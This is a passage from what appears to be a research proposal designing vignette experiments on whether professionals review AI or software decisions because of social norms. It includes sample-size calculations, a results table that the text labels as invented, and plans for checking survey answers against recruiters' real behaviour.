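Detecting the interaction takes more people than detecting a difference between two versions, because the interaction contains the random error of four averages instead of two. Its variance is therefore twice as large, and the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. Detecting an interaction of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 785 people per version, or 3,140 for one field and 12,560 for all four. The four-field total is slightly more than the number of people surveyed in the nine-country study. Detecting an interaction half as large would take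 four times as many people.

*Would I regret being different?* needed only 242 participants by its own calculation, partly because it planned for a medium-sized effect. A study of sign-off should plan for a smaller one, because in the studies by Deutchman and colleagues, learning how common an act was changed participants' own intentions by only about 0.1 standard deviations. Most of those acts were bad, though, and participants may have been reluctant to admit they would copy them.

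Researchers could hardly find 3,140 benefits officials who use the same kind of software. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), a study of how using AI affects people's willingness to ask colleagues for help, used 36 versions of a workplace story and showed each participant ten. Each practitioner could likewise rate all four versions of Sam's story. Testing the interaction would then require about 785(1 − *r*) people in total, where *r* is the correlation between one person's ratings of different versions. If that correlation is 0.5, about 393 practitioners per field would be enough.

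Having each practitioner rate all four versions also shows which practitioners need both expectations, but it may reveal the study's purpose to them. The researchers should therefore randomize the order of the versions and check whether each practitioner's first rating alone gives a similar pattern across the group.

### Reading an invented set of results

The averages below are invented. We assume they come from practitioners in each field, with 785 people per version and a standard deviation of 2.5. The 95% margin of error is then about 0.25 points for a difference between two averages and about 0.35 for an interaction.

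| Field | Most do it, most think one should | Most do it, few think one should | Few do it, most think one should | Few do it, few think one should | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 8.0 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Lending | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Medicine | 8.4 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 8.2 | −0.1 |
| Government | 7.7 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

In **hiring**, human sign-off looks like a social norm. Colleagues' conduct alone raises the rating by 0.5 points and their opinion alone raises it by 0.7, but together they raise it by 3.1, so most of the rise depends on having both. The small separate effects suggest that one expectation is enough for some recruiters, and the rating of 4.9 with neither suggests that some would read the applications anyway.

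**Lending** looks like a descriptive norm, because the rating rises by 2.5 points when most colleagues review refusals and hardly changes with their opinions. The same pattern would appear if loan officers treated colleagues' conduct as information about the software. The diagnosis is therefore doubtful if respondents in the "few" versions guessed that the software made fewer mistakes. The lottery version would help to settle which explanation is right. If the gap fell from 2.5 points to 0.3 there, most of the original effect probably came from what respondents inferred about the software.

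In medicine, the ratings show no sign that expectations matter, but they are so close to the top of the scale that an effect has little room to appear. Deutchman and colleagues had this problem with good behaviour and left it out of their main analysis. Before concluding that doctors review renewals unconditionally, the researchers should make the review more burdensome in every version, for example by making it take two hours a day, until the ratings fall towards the middle of the scale. If the four averages are still equal, the conclusion is much safer.

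**Government** fits none of Bicchieri's types. Colleagues' approval raises the rating by 2.6 points whether or not those colleagues review decisions themselves. Officials may want esteem or fear disapproval, or they may treat their colleagues' opinion as evidence of what is right. A follow-up story could state that nobody will learn what the official did. If approval then no longer raised the rating, the first explanation would be more likely.

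### Why would doctors review regardless?

If the result for medicine held up, a doctor's reason for reviewing the decision could be a moral rule, legal duty, self-interest or custom. The story states that the law does not require a review, but respondents may not have believed it. Further versions of the story could change one fact at a time while keeping both expectations low.

| Change to the story | Explanation it supports if ratings fall |
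|---|---|
| The medical board confirms in writing that doctors need not review these renewals | Legal duty |
| No patient, court or employer can ever blame the doctor for a wrong renewal | Self-interest, in the form of protection from blame |
| A review never finds a mistake | Concern for preventing harm, which could be self-interested or moral |
| The clinic began the reviews for older software, and nobody has asked since whether they are still useful | Custom |

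If ratings stayed high after all four changes, the best remaining explanation would be a moral rule that patients deserve a doctor's attention. Researchers could check this explanation against doctors' answers about what the character should do and why. A doctor who writes "patients are people, not prescriptions" probably has a different reason from one who writes "the board could change its mind".

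Because one doctor may have two sufficient reasons, the researchers should also include a version that removes legal duty and blame together.

### Results that would count against a norm

The researchers should publish their criteria before collecting data, because almost any pattern can look like a norm afterwards. The hypothesis that sign-off is a social norm in a given field would fail if any of the following happened:

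- Practitioners gave about the same ratings in all four versions, away from the ends of the scale, and the check questions showed that they believed the story.
- Ratings depended only on colleagues' conduct or only on their opinions.
- The interaction appeared in the main version but vanished in the lottery version, and respondents there still regarded the immediate team as Sam's colleagues.
- Only the public showed the pattern, and practitioners did not.

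The experiment might instead show that practitioners respond to both the empirical and normative expectations in the vignette, but believe that few of their real colleagues review decisions or think they should. On Bicchieri's account, the norm could still exist without being followed, but it would not explain why some practitioners keep reviewing decisions.

Results with two separate effects and a small interaction are harder to classify. One reasonable rule is to diagnose a social norm only if the interaction is clearly above zero and at least half of the practitioners who rated all four versions predict a review only when both expectations are high. A rating of 6 or more could count as predicting a review, but this cutoff is arbitrary, so the researchers should also report the results for cutoffs of 5 and 7.

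### Checking the answers against real conduct

Vignette answers can be a poor predictor of behavior when norms are strong and following them is burdensome, so recruiters' answers need to be checked against what they do at work. Many employers' software could record whether a recruiter opened an application before approving its rejection, and for how long, though a recruiter may open an application without reading it. With the recruiters' general consent, a company could also add invented applicants who meet every requirement but whom the software rejects, and count how many of these rejections each recruiter overturns.

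Transfers between teams would help show whether colleagues influence how often a recruiter opens rejected applications. Suppose a recruiter who opens 90% of them joins a team that opens 20%. If her rate falls within a few months, her colleagues may have influenced her, but so may a heavier workload or a different manager. Researchers could compare her with recruiters who moved between teams with similar workloads and opening rates. The logs would not record what her new colleagues think she should do, so researchers would also need the staff survey.

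A stronger test would tell a random half of the teams how many recruiters in their own department actually read the applications and how many think they should. If recruiters follow a social norm, those who had underestimated both figures should read more and those who had overestimated both should read less. The company would have to decide in advance whether it could accept the risk that less reading poses to applicants. Whole teams should receive the information together, because colleagues would pass it on.

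With the recruiters' permission, an independent researcher could then link each recruiter's vignette answers to their later behavior. If the vignette measures what it should, learning the true figures should most change the behavior of recruiters who predicted that Sam would read the applications only when both expectations were high.
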